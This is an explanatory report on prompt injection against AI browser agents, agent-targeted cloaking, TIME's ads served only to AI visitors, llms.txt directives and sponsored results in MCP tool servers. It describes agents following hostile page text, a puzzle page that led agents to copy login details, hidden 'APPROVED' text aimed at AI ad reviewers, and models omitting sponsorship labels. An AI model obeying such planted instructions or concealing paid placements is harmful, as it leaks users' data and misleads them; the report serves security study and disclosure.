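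The theft used a simplified injection on the researchers' own test pages. A separate test checked whether agents would follow a page's instructions. The page asked for certain words in two text boxes, and the user told the agent to do whatever the page specified, which favors an attacker. Atlas complied, but Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to take instructions from the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were not trying to develop sophisticated injections, so the refusals don't show that a better one would fail.

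Unlike the other agents in the study, Claude for Chrome can also run its own code in any page or frame. In one test, it followed a frame's instructions to change the surrounding page, though only after the user approved. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes similar attacks on several AI browsers, ranging from spreading false information to leaking data between sites.

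An agent can also retain false information after it leaves a page. Near the end of the Washington tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice likes, and it listed seven, gathered from earlier chats and pages on different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a phishing page could plant a wrong phone number for the user's bank in the same way, though they did not test such an attack. The agent might recognize the page as fake at the time but later repeat the number without connecting it to that page.

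### A page built as a game

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack that worked on all six agents it tested: Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The user visited a page containing a puzzle and asked the agent to play. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. It then sent the agent to an address that redirected to the user's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, where the agent copied login details and gave them to the attacker. The details were in a harmless text file made for the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

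LayerX argues that the game persuaded the agents that normal rules no longer applied. That may be right, but LayerX reports no comparison with a page containing only a direct request for the same file, so we can't tell how much the game contributed. The agents may have copied the file because the user had asked them to complete the puzzle and copying it was the next step.

### What would work from an ad slot

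The puzzle would not work from an ad slot because it needs several rounds of interaction and a user who has asked the agent to play. An ad could link to it, but the agent would have to click and then take up a game unrelated to its task. Google's ad review also covers the page an ad leads to.

The forged "Read More" button needs only a little text, but that text has to appear in the numbered list, so a picture of a button would not work. Text in a frame might not work either, at least in Claude for Chrome. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests suggested that this agent received frames from other origins only as pictures. If that is still true, an ad in such a frame could not add an entry to the list, but an ad that a script writes directly into the page could.

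An advertiser would also have to give the correct element number for the button. Someone posting a review can choose the product page and count its elements, but a banner may appear on thousands of pages with different layouts. A sponsored listing in an online shop seems a more likely way to deliver the attack, because the seller writes the text, the shop displays it in its own page, and a purchase button may be nearby. The shop would still have to accept a listing containing an odd-looking line, and any change to the elements above the button could make the number wrong.

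The Comet attack could more easily have come from a framed ad. In early 2026, Comet and Chrome with Gemini could read text in a frame from another origin, even when the text was scrolled out of view. But Comet's built-in ad blocker might have removed the ad first, and Gemini refused the only injection that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried on it. Google has also designed Chrome's agent to hide unrelated frames.

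An ad would also need a way to send the stolen data back. On Reddit, the agent could post a reply, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner's published example used a form that submits itself. An ad that is only an image and a link has no form, but some banners can contain their own HTML, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out, and could include one. To steal data from the surrounding page on Atlas, an ad would therefore probably have to be this kind of banner. Its instructions could be part of the image, because Atlas also seemed to see frames only visually.

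Hidden text would be less useful in a framed ad than on an ordinary page. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome read hidden elements on the main page but apparently not in frames from other origins. Comet and Gemini read text in frames but did not read hidden elements on the main page. In the versions tested, an advertiser would probably have had to leave the instructions visible, where a reviewer could find them. White text on a white background, which the study did not test, might be an exception because it is not hidden in the page's code.

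A false statement would be the easiest attack to fit into an ad because it needs no form, click or element number and looks like ordinary advertising copy. The agent would only have to read the ad and store the statement. A reviewer should reject an ad that gives a false number for a bank, but a wrong claim about a competitor's product might be harder to spot.

Neither these researchers nor AdInject's submitted an ad to a platform, so we don't know which of these attacks would pass review. Some AI tools may never receive such ads. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) looked at ads from more than 30 networks and exchanges and found that they do not survive web scraping. That study was about training data, but an assistant that reads scraped copies of pages would probably miss the ads too. The products in this section, however, run in a real browser, which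 loads ads as it would for a person.

### Vendors' responses and failed fixes

The researchers reported their findings to the companies, which reacted very differently. The table shows how four of them responded.

| Company | Forged page data | Access to frames | Puzzle page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Acknowledged | Declined the report | Fixed |
| Anthropic | Acknowledged | No reply | Patch failed |
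| Google | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Not tested |
| Perplexity | Not tested | Declined the report | Closed without a fix |

The forged-data reports also covered attacks on coding agents and other assistants, including OpenAI's, although OpenAI's Atlas browser had resisted the fake button. Nanobrowser had not replied when Choi and colleagues published, and they reported no fixes from the other vendors. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond to LayerX.

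OpenAI declined the report about frames because the researchers did not have a complete prompt injection attack. On this view, the model may read across frames as long as it resists hostile text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider the access itself a weakness, because no model can guarantee that resistance. Their position is more convincing than OpenAI's when an agent is logged in to email or a bank, where one successful injection could do serious harm. But an agent that can't read frames at all may also be unable to use an embedded booking form or payment page.

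The Comet case shows how hard it can be to confirm a fix. A test that repeats the original attack can miss a variation that still works. Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity had an initial fix within two days. Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to be blocked, and Brave published its account a week later. Further testing after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

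A demonstration proves that an attack was possible in the version tested, but not how often it works. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behaviour if they saw an agent do it once. If they didn't see it on the first attempt, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't measure whether an attack works in 5% of attempts or 95%. It can also miss rare behaviour. An agent that fails one time in 20 would pass four attempts in a row about 81% of the time.

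The results also become outdated quickly. During the Washington tests, Google gave Chrome's agent the ability to type into pages, so a result that had been correct a few weeks earlier became wrong. Updates can also remove weaknesses, and the Comet demonstration is now more than a year old.

How long a fix lasts probably depends on what it changes. If a company trains its model to refuse a particular trick, an attacker can try different wording. Random element codes are a more durable fix for the fake button, because rewording the review does not reveal the code. But they don't stop a plain command like the one in the Reddit comment.

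## What live websites show to agents

Researchers wrote the hostile text in all the attacks described so far. Security companies have searched public web pages for instructions that other people have aimed at AI systems. Most of what they found was crude or harmless, but they also found a scam ad with hidden text for an AI ad reviewer and several attempts to make agents pay for something.

A search like this finds only text sent to the searcher's own software. A website can recognize an agent by name and send it a different page. In July 2026, TIME magazine began doing this to sell ads that only AI systems read.

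### Instructions found on public pages

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive collects two to three billion pages a month, and the search covered static sites such as blogs and forums but not social media. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers looked for known injection phrases, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches.

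Most of the many false matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. Even a security company's warning can look like an injection. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

The genuine injections included pranks, helpful guidance, and attempts to keep AI systems away or promote a site in AI search results. A small number were attempts to steal data, including an instruction for the AI to email a computer's password file and login keys. Google found few advanced attacks of the kind that researchers had published in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious detections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the attacks were still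 unsophisticated, according to a summary on daily.dev.

An archived page shows what its author wanted an agent to do, but not whether any agent did it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* describes the injections found in two large scans, one by Google, as mostly crude and reports that the models tested ignored most of them.

Other companies have published individual cases instead of surveys, so their reports can't show how common such pages are. In April 2026, Forcepoint described ten injections with aims such as financial fraud and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. A Forcepoint researcher said that the danger depends on the agent's privileges and a browser assistant that can only summarize is low-risk.

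In July, Zscaler described a payment scam posing as software documentation and an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them, then hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. Attackers could also buy ads to bring agents to such pages.

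Four of Unit 42's examples were attempts at unauthorized payments. In one, the description of a software service's paid "Pro" plan included an instruction to send the user to the subscription page and start a Google login. This is close to ordinary advertising, since the page was already trying to sell the plan. The user would be harmed only if the agent took the sales text as permission to subscribe, much as the agents in the sweepstake experiment took their task as permission.

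Another site imitated a well-known betting company. Visible text in its footer described the site as the official one and the only trustworthy source. A person might dismiss this as a boast, but an assistant looking for the company's official site could repeat it as fact.

### A scam ad written for an AI reviewer

In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text written for an AI system that checks ads, including a claim that a compliance team had already validated the ad and many repetitions of the word "APPROVED". Unit 42 considers this the first known real-world attempt to use prompt injection to get past an AI ad reviewer.

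The page contained 24 injection attempts. Some used text that was zero-sized, positioned off the screen or white on a white background. Others repeated the command in several languages or tried to insert a false "approved" result into the reviewer's data. One piece of text was encoded, and a script decoded it only after a delay, when a quick scan would have finished.

The author labelled the methods in the code with names such as "Layer 1", and seems more likely to have been trying every known trick than to have found one that worked. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working ad checker.

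The attempt matters because ad platforms rely heavily on software to review ads. If an injection could fool that software, an attacker could use one piece of text to get an ad approved and another to mislead the agents that later read it. A platform should be harder to fool this way if it also renders the page and checks only what a person would see.

### Pages that only agents receive

Agent-targeted cloaking means serving an AI agent different content from what a person sees at the same address. Spammers have long used cloaking against search engines, showing the crawler a respectable page and sending visitors to something else. Those visitors could see that the page didn't match the search result. A user who relies on an agent sees only the agent's answer and has no reason to suspect that the agent was shown a different page.

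*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a malicious website could single out agents. The attacker's server checks each visitor for signs of an agent, such as a declared name, an IP address in a data centre or traces of browser automation software. It sends people and security crawlers a harmless page, but sends agents a copy with hidden instructions or a different page altogether. The instructions can also tell the agent to finish the user's task afterwards, so that nothing seems wrong.

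Zychlinski built a test site with documentation for programmers. The site showed visiting agents a different page, which required a secret key stored on the user's computer and included the command for reading it. Cursor, a coding tool, disclosed the key with all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This was one page in one coding tool, with models from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work today. But it shows that a cloaked page doesn't need hidden text. Since no person will see the agent's copy, the attacker can write the demand in visible text and make it look like a normal login step. Defences that remove invisible text wouldn't help.

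Cloaking also has legitimate uses. Some sites serve a simplified copy that is easier for software to read, and others send decoy pages to scrapers that ignore the sites' rules.

### Comparing an agent's page with a browser's

In November 2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* presented PARALLAX, a system that looks for cloaking by requesting the same page as an agent and as a browser. The researchers ran it in October on the 10,000 most popular web domains. Many of these domains don't serve an ordinary web page, and others are duplicates, such as the 137 country domains of one search engine, so 4,705 sites remained.

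PARALLAX requested each site's homepage and up to two inner pages as Chrome and under 15 other names, including an invented research bot and ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software declares when it fetches a page for a ChatGPT user. All the requests came from the same program on the same network and imitated Chrome's technical details. Only the User-Agent string, the name a visitor declares, changed.

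If two copies differ, the site may have reacted to the name, or the page may have changed between requests as its ads and headlines rotated. PARALLAX therefore fetched each page as Chrome three times, at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. Each page took 18 requests and a minute or two.

To compare two copies, PARALLAX breaks their main text into overlapping sequences of five words. The difference *d* is one minus the share of all these sequences that appear in both copies, so it is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. The agent's score is then:

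Δ = min[*d*(first Chrome, agent), *d*(last Chrome, agent)] − *d*(first Chrome, last Chrome)

Suppose the first and last Chrome copies differ by 0.10. If the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.13, its score is 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX treats the difference as normal change. A difference of 0.40 would give a score of 0.30, and PARALLAX would flag the page.

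This score can miss a short ad on a long page. Adding 60 words to a 3,000-word article changes *d* by only about 0.02. PARALLAX therefore also counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither the first nor the last Chrome copy. It then subtracts the amount of new text the page normally gains between visits and flags the page if the result exceeds a threshold of 8 to 16 words. The threshold is higher for pages that change more.

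The researchers set these thresholds by treating the middle Chrome request as if it came from an agent, so any flag would be a false alarm. Using half the sites, they chose thresholds that kept false alarms to at most 1% of sites, then measured a false-alarm rate of 0.9% on the other half. Simply comparing each copy with the first Chrome copy would have raised false alarms on 7.2% of sites, almost as many as it flagged for the AI names. PARALLAX found 97% of the changes planted in test pages.

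### Mostly refusals, and few altered pages

The table shows the share of sites that refused each visitor or showed it altered content.

| Declared name | Refused | Altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, repeated as a check | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
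| GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Most of the altered content had nothing to do with AI. ChatGPT-User got altered content on 4.6% of sites and the invented bot on 2.9%, so only about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly 80 sites, seem specific to ChatGPT-User's name. Much of the rest consists of shorter or simpler pages that sites send to any visitor that isn't a browser. Googlebot received altered pages more often than any of the AI names.

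Refusals were far more common, and many came from the companies that deliver and protect websites rather than from the sites' published policies. Cloudflare and Akamai serve 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. When AI agents fetching pages for a user were refused, the site's robots.txt file, which states its rules for automated visitors, did not bar them in 88% of cases.

The 21% figure probably overstates how often sites refuse the real ChatGPT, because PARALLAX used ChatGPT's name from an address that OpenAI doesn't own. A careful site should refuse such a visitor as a possible impostor. The researchers also had Anthropic's real fetcher try to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation of Claude-User, and it retrieved 77%. The sites blocked it on only 2%, while the fetcher itself declined to open another 14%, for example because of the site's robots.txt. They didn't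 run a similar test on OpenAI's fetcher.

Smaller developers are worse off because they have no well-known addresses to prove who they are, although signed requests could give them another way to do so. Developers also have a reason to disguise their agents, because 61% of the refusals disappeared when the researchers' program identified itself as Chrome instead of an AI agent.

Shopping sites refused the AI fetchers more often than most sites did. The refusal rate was 29.3% for shopping sites, compared with 21.7% for news sites and 11.5% for software and documentation sites. Of the shopping sites, 7.5% also altered content for AI visitors, well above the overall rate. PARALLAX skipped shopping carts and login pages, so it doesn't show whether agents get different treatment when they try to buy something.

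To see whether refusals affect users, the researchers gave six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, either the page a browser received or the block page an agent received. The models' answers differed materially between these two versions 83 to 100 percentage points more often than between two browser copies of the same page. An agent that can search elsewhere might still find an answer, but it would come from a different source.

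### TIME's ads for machines

Text written for AI systems and withheld from browsers was very rare. The researchers checked the likely cases by hand and found it on four sites. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave every AI visitor a page with text sponsored by a bank that neither people nor Googlebot received.

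The study doesn't name the publisher, but it cites an earlier report about the same one, Schmalbach's *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (2026). TIME had been open about the ads. In June, Southern's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026) reported that TIME had been blocking AI bots by default and admitting only approved ones. On 28 July, TIME began serving ads to the roughly 70 agents it admits, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The first advertisers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute.

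TIME's executives explained the plan in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, published two days after the launch. TIME had begun converting its pages to markdown, a plain-text format without the site's design or images, to make them easier for AI systems to read. An advertising company called Mobian writes the ads from a client's brief and, once the client approves them, inserts them into the markdown pages. TIME sells one ad per page, at a premium.

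In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) requested TIME's pages under different names and found that the version served depended on the name. Visitors identifying as Chrome, Googlebot or Microsoft's Bingbot got the ordinary page. Visitors using names from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity got the markdown version, and about a quarter of those pages contained an ad between the headline and the article. PARALLAX found an ad on each of the three TIME pages it sampled in October, but three pages are too few to show that the ads had become more common.

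The ads look more like reference pages than banners. Ally's ad begins with a sponsored-content label, followed by a definition of the bank, tables of facts with a column for sources, and seven questions with answers. The questions are ones people ask chatbots, such as which online banks charge no ATM fees and which banks offer early access to wages, and Ally is the first bank named in each answer. On pages with an ad, the ad made up 41 to 70% of the text sent to the agent, and in most cases it was longer than the journalism.

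Schmalbach's finding that TIME blocked GPTBot and ChatGPT-User was probably an artefact of the test. Lane at first found the same thing using curl, a command-line program for fetching web pages. When a different program sent the same names, TIME served the markdown pages and the ads to both. Lane suspects that TIME's bot protection recognized curl by the way it sets up an encrypted connection and blocked its requests as fake. PARALLAX, which imitated Chrome's connection, also found that every AI name got the ads.

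These ads reach software that identifies itself as AI when it fetches pages. An agent that uses an ordinary browser and doesn't identify itself would normally get the same page as its user, with the usual ads.

### Perplexity's objection and TIME's answer

Perplexity, which licenses TIME's journalism, blocked TIME's ads for AI agents from influencing its search index. Its spokesman called the ads deceptive and warned that publishers using them could lose standing in the index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*, published on 11 August. Perplexity did not explain how it defined "deceptive" or how the block worked.

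Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, replied that the ads give a model current, sourced information from the brand, which the model can use or ignore. TIME did not comment at first. In September, its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told The Media Copilot that the format was "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to an AI crawler. TIME had shown Perplexity the markdown and ordinary pages side by side and had not changed its position. Howard also said that Perplexity's crawlers had not slowed down.

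TIME has a point about disclosure, since the ad names the advertiser and carries a label that no rule required TIME to add. The text published from the ads contains claims about the advertiser, not commands to the model, so it isn't prompt injection as defined here.

The label reaches the model, but the person who needs it is reading the model's answer. Many AI systems split a page into pieces and retrieve only those that match a question. As Lane points out, a piece from the middle of the ad would contain the bank's claims and TIME's web address but no label. If a system cut a 20-kilobyte ad into ten equal pieces, only the first would be marked as sponsored. A model given only unmarked pieces could then mistakenly present the bank's marketing as TIME's reporting.

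Perplexity's complaint is therefore more convincing about what users may experience than about what TIME intended. TIME could fix much of the problem by repeating the label in every question and answer. That would probably make the ads less valuable, since advertisers are partly paying for the authority of TIME's name. AI companies would still have to keep the label and show it to users, and Fast Company Middle East notes that no settled standard requires this.

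It is also unclear whether the ads work. Mobian, which makes the ads, measures their effect itself. It asks AI search engines the questions from the ad, which it chose, and tracks how the brand appears in the answers. A more convincing test would randomly assign similar brands to run ads or not, and ask questions that the ads don't contain.

Howard argues that an ad shown to an agent may be worth more than one shown to a person, because AI companies store what they read. He cites TIME articles that get more visits from AI services than citations in AI answers. He considers this impossible unless the models had kept the information. A simpler explanation is that the tools for counting citations miss many of them.

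Other publishers may soon follow TIME. A company called Oasy sells a similar system to publishers. Fast Company Middle East describes Oasy's approach as more aggressive because it inserts an advertiser's message written specifically for the bot.

### Files that tell models what to recommend

Websites can also address language models openly by publishing a file called llms.txt, which describes the site and points models to useful pages. This isn't cloaking, because anyone can read the file, though few people would think to look for it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found the file on 1,144 of 6,648 domains (17%).

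Most of these files aren't written to influence a model's opinions, but the owners of about 70 sites used theirs to tell models how to describe the company, to prefer its own pages to other sources, or to recommend a particular product when a user makes a general request. A few sites put similar instructions in their markdown pages. One company told AI assistants which categories not to place it in.

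To test whether such directives work, the researchers collected 66 of them. For each one, a language model wrote questions that an ordinary user might ask and whose answers the directive would change. This produced 118 questions about 59 sites. Six open models then answered each question using the site's homepage and the relevant part of its llms.txt file, once with the directive and once without it. Another model judged whether each answer followed the directive, without knowing whether the answering model had seen it.

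Including the directive raised the share of answers that followed it by an average of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 11), or about eight more answers out of 118 for each model. A system prompt marking the retrieved text as untrusted data made such answers less common overall, but the directive still added 6.7 points.

The warning may have failed because many of these directives resemble useful information. If a software company writes that beginners should choose its starter plan, a model can treat this as a fact about the product rather than an order. The advice might even be good. The researchers measured whether the answers changed but did not measure whether they became worse for the user.

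The effect in practice could be smaller or larger than in the test. The test used only questions where the directive mattered and gave the models the file, which a real agent may never open. The models were also fairly small open ones, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models. However, a directive costs a site almost nothing and could affect every agent that reads it.

### What text searches miss

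An archive such as Common Crawl contains only what sites send to its crawler. TIME refused that crawler when Lane tested it, so a search of the archive like Google's could not find TIME's agent ads. Such a search would also miss any cloaked page shown only to particular visitors. PARALLAX avoids this problem by using the agents' names, but it can't use their real addresses, and it would miss a page that a site served only to verified software from OpenAI or Anthropic.

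Searching for known phrases can also miss persuasive text, which doesn't need to contain a command. Ally's questions and answers would pass most injection filters. PARALLAX's list of suspicious phrases caught only one of the four sites that sent AI visitors text addressed to them. The researchers found the other three by reading the text.

Text searches also miss words inside images. A search that doesn't run a page's scripts can miss text that a script adds later, like the delayed injection in the scam ad. PARALLAX's main search did not run scripts either.

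That is a serious gap for advertising, because scripts load most display ads after the page opens, and web scraping misses them. PARALLAX also discounts rotating ads as part of a page's normal changes. These surveys therefore can't measure how likely a hostile ad is to reach a page, which is the figure missing from the earlier calculation of harm.

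## Ads delivered to agents as data through tool servers

An agent can shop for its user without opening a web page. Many developers run servers that software can query directly, and the agent can send one a search and get back a list of products as text or data. Some of these lists contain paid placements. The user normally sees only the answer that the model writes afterwards, not the list or any labels on it.

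### One shopping query, step by step

The common standard for tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Agents use it to call external tools and receive the results as text or data.

Suppose a user asks for waterproof walking boots under $120. The agent's software, called the client in MCP, has already retrieved a list of tools from a shopping server, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model chooses the search tool and fills in the product and price limit, and the client sends the request. The server returns five pairs of boots. The first pair costs $118 and has "[Sponsored]" after its name. The client adds the list to the model's context, and the model recommends the $118 pair because reviewers liked its grip.

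On a shop's website, the user would have seen the word "Sponsored" next to the boots. When a tool server returns the listing, only the model reads that label, and it can repeat it, reword it or leave it out. It may drop the label because a short recommendation omits most of what the server returned. In the flight-booking experiments described earlier, models often failed to mention sponsorship even though it was stated in their instructions.

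The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server annotate each piece of content with its intended audience (the user, the model or both), its priority and when it last changed, but it has no annotation for payment. It also recommends that clients show users which tools the model can call, and ask for confirmation before operations. Users could then see that the agent searched a shop, but not that the shop's first result was an ad.

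### How researchers looked for the ads

In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues took a census of ads on public MCP servers. No complete list of these servers exists, so the researchers searched for ad networks that serve agents, for software packages with "mcp" in their name, and for web addresses containing "mcp" in the public logs of security certificates. They also crawled 41 directories of servers and extracted addresses from configuration files that users had posted on GitHub.

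This produced 332,130 remote addresses, or endpoints. On 12 November, the researchers sent each one MCP's opening handshake without logging in, and 101,363 completed it and listed what they offered. Another 159,724 required credentials, so the census did not count any ads on those. It may also have missed some of the newest servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision of the standard removed the handshake, so a server built only for the new version might not have answered.

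The researchers looked for ads by calling the tools and checking the results. To avoid buying anything or charging an advertiser for a view, they called only tools that read information, judging by the server's own declaration or a verb in the tool's name. They also excluded tools that handled private data or recorded ad views and clicks. This left 463,551 of nearly 1.2 million tools. A language model wrote a query for each, and 214,186 tools returned a usable result. The search would miss ads that appear only when an agent adds something to a basket.

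Software then searched for signs of advertising, such as sponsored labels, affiliate identifiers and the addresses of known ad networks. Many matches were false. For example, "ad" can stand for Active Directory, a Microsoft product, and a "sponsor" may be funding a clinical trial. Language models therefore reviewed the servers with strong signs, plus random samples of the others, and a server counted only if two reviewers agreed. They accepted an item as an ad only if a sponsored mark, an affiliate link or a statement by the server's owner showed a paid relationship.

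The researchers also examined packages, which users install to run a server on their own computer. They read the code of 122,656 packages without running it.

### Few servers with ads, but many ad networks

Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on 579 of the 101,363 open endpoints (0.57%). Of those, 226 returned an ad when called. The other 353 had descriptions that mentioned sponsored or affiliate content but returned no confirmed ad. Among the packages, 52 (0.04%) added ads to their results by default, and another 18 would do so if the person installing them supplied an advertising or affiliate identifier.

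The true share is probably higher. The researchers extrapolate from their random samples to estimate that about 496 of the servers they could sample return ads, more than twice the number they confirmed. Their definition also excludes ads that leave no trace in the server's response. If a boot maker privately pays a shopping server for first place and the server returns a plain link with no label, the researchers count the boots as an ordinary result.

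The 0.57% figure also doesn't measure how often users' agents encounter ads. The census counts a hobby project the same as a large shopping service, and it has no data on how many people use each server. Many MCP servers have nothing to do with shopping, so ads could be common in shopping queries even if few servers carry them.

Pouryousef and colleagues found few ads, even though they also confirmed 173 ad networks that target agents. Of these networks, 107 place ads only in chat apps and agent clients, so their ads never pass through a tool server. Another 39 offer software for agents or MCP servers, and 27 run their own MCP server. Only ten servers in the census had metadata that referred to any of these networks. The researchers confirmed each network from its documentation and packages, which show that it offers ads but not whether it has many advertisers.

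### Who inserts the ads

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 5,163 ads from the 226 servers. They attributed 54.4% to the server's owner and 4.0% to an outside data supplier or third-party content. They couldn't identify who had inserted the other 41.7%. The best-supported source was the owner on 116 servers and an outside party on four, and the researchers couldn't identify one on the other 106.

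These figures are skewed towards server owners because their ads are the easiest to recognize. A link that goes through the server's own web address clearly identifies the owner, whereas an affiliate identifier alone shows only who earns the commission. Some of the unexplained ads may therefore come from ad networks.

In 49 of the 52 packages, both rounds of review attributed the ads to the owner. In 27 of these, the package's own code adds the paid element, such as an Amazon affiliate tag. The other 22 pass on links from a remote system that the researchers couldn't inspect, so the evidence for attributing those ads to the owner is mostly the owner's own statements. The remaining three packages come from one developer and show a sponsored card from an ad network called Lulu.

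Most owners earn money through affiliate links rather than by selling placements. The census found that owners had added affiliate links on 97 servers and sponsored items on nine. An affiliate link may do the user little harm, because the same product might have appeared without it, while a sponsored item can push a better product down the list or off it. But affiliate commission also gives owners a reason to favour shops that pay it. The census could not test whether any owner had reordered results for that reason.

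Server owners insert their own ads, so each owner has to be persuaded separately to use a standard label. If a few ad networks placed most of these ads instead, persuading those networks would solve much of the problem.

### How the ads follow the query

Pouryousef and colleagues next tested whether the ads change with the user's request. They tested 171 tools that accept free-text searches, using two topics for each. For most tools, they searched for each topic once in neutral words and once as a purchase request, such as "buy walking boots online". For the rest, they replaced the purchase request with a narrower question. They ran all four queries in each of five rounds, 15 minutes apart.

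They compared the ads in two responses using Jaccard similarity, the number of ads in both responses divided by the number of different ads in either:

*J* = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the neutral query returns ads for boots 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the purchase query returns ads for boots 3, 4, 5 and 6. The two responses contain six different ads and share two of them, so *J* is 2/6, or about 0.33. *J* ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

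When the researchers repeated the same query, *J* averaged 0.938, so the ads varied little by chance. Changing the topic lowered *J* by 0.42, and changing only the intent lowered it by 0.40. Either change left *J* a little above 0.5, which is about the similarity between two lists of ten ads that have seven in common.

Tools varied widely around this average. The topic had no effect on the ads for 45% of the tools, while another 29% replaced almost all of their ads when the topic changed.

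The experiment shows that the paid links depend on the query, but not whether an advertiser or an ordinary search function chose them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is targeting ads at the user. If a server adds an affiliate tag to every product link, a search for tents will return different "ads" from a search for boots because the products are different. Adding "buy" and "online" to a search can also change which products match.

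### What reaches the model

The researchers checked five kinds of information, drawn from US and EU disclosure rules, for each of 6,499 ads (including duplicates).

| Information supplied with the ad | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| A label such as "Sponsored" | 9.3% |
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |
| The commercial relationship, such as a commission | 28.7% |
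| Separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |

No ad had all five, and 42.2% had none. Even a model that passed on everything it received would give the user no disclosure for those ads. The true proportion with no disclosure is probably higher, because the census included an unlabelled ad only if a link or statement revealed that it was an ad.

Ads whose details came in separate data fields supplied an average of three of the five elements, compared with 1.17 for ads marked within ordinary text. Part of that difference is automatic, because a field called "sponsored" both labels the item and sets it apart. Disclosures in the server's general description were the least useful, averaging 0.26 elements per ad.

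Responses to commercial queries contained explicit disclosures more often than responses to general ones (16.4% versus 7.6%), but this was because different tools returned ads for the two types of query. Among the 100 tools that returned ads for both, the type of query made no difference to disclosure.

The links were often uninformative too, and 64.9% didn't show where they led. Of all links, 41.0% went first to the server owner's web address, with a path that might be just a short code. Another 23.9% went through an affiliate network without naming the shop. These redirects have a legitimate use, since they let the owner or network record who sent the customer. But an agent can't check that such a link leads to the boot maker's real site without opening it.

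Ordinary ad blockers would catch few of these links. EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched 292 of the 6,499, or 4.5%. Nearly half the links start at the server owner's own address, and blocking that whole address would also block the server's ordinary content. Many others are normal shop links with an affiliate identifier added at the end.

### Disclosure rules written for people

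US law judges an ad by its effect on people. In its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says it considers the "net impression" an ad leaves on consumers acting reasonably. An ad is deceptive if it misleads them about its nature or source in a way likely to affect their decisions. The statement describes a 1960s newspaper column that advertised restaurants but read like an independent review. The FTC concluded that the column needed the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to the text.

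What the statement says about search engines is closer to the boots example. It says people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so it is deceptive not to disclose clearly and prominently that a result is paid. A shopping tool's product list is much like a page of search results, so the user would have the same reason to want paid products labeled. But the user receives only the model's selection from the list.

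The Federal Trade Commission's advice to businesses describes "clear and conspicuous" as "a performance standard, not a font size". The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2015) notes that a disclosure must be clear and prominent on every device and platform where consumers may see the ad. If the model drops the word "Sponsored", the user gets no disclosure, and under this standard it makes little difference that the model received a label.

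Responsibility is harder to assign. The server's owner supplied a label and can't control what the model writes. The company that makes the client controls the display, but it may have earned nothing from the ad and not known that the list contained one. The FTC wrote its statement years before agents like these existed. Responsibility is easier to assign when the owner takes a commission and supplies no disclosure, because then nobody further along had one to pass on.

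The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific about what people must be told. Article 26, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers online platforms that present ads on their interfaces. For each ad, users must be able to tell in real time that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, and who paid for it if that is someone else. The platform must also explain why they are seeing it.

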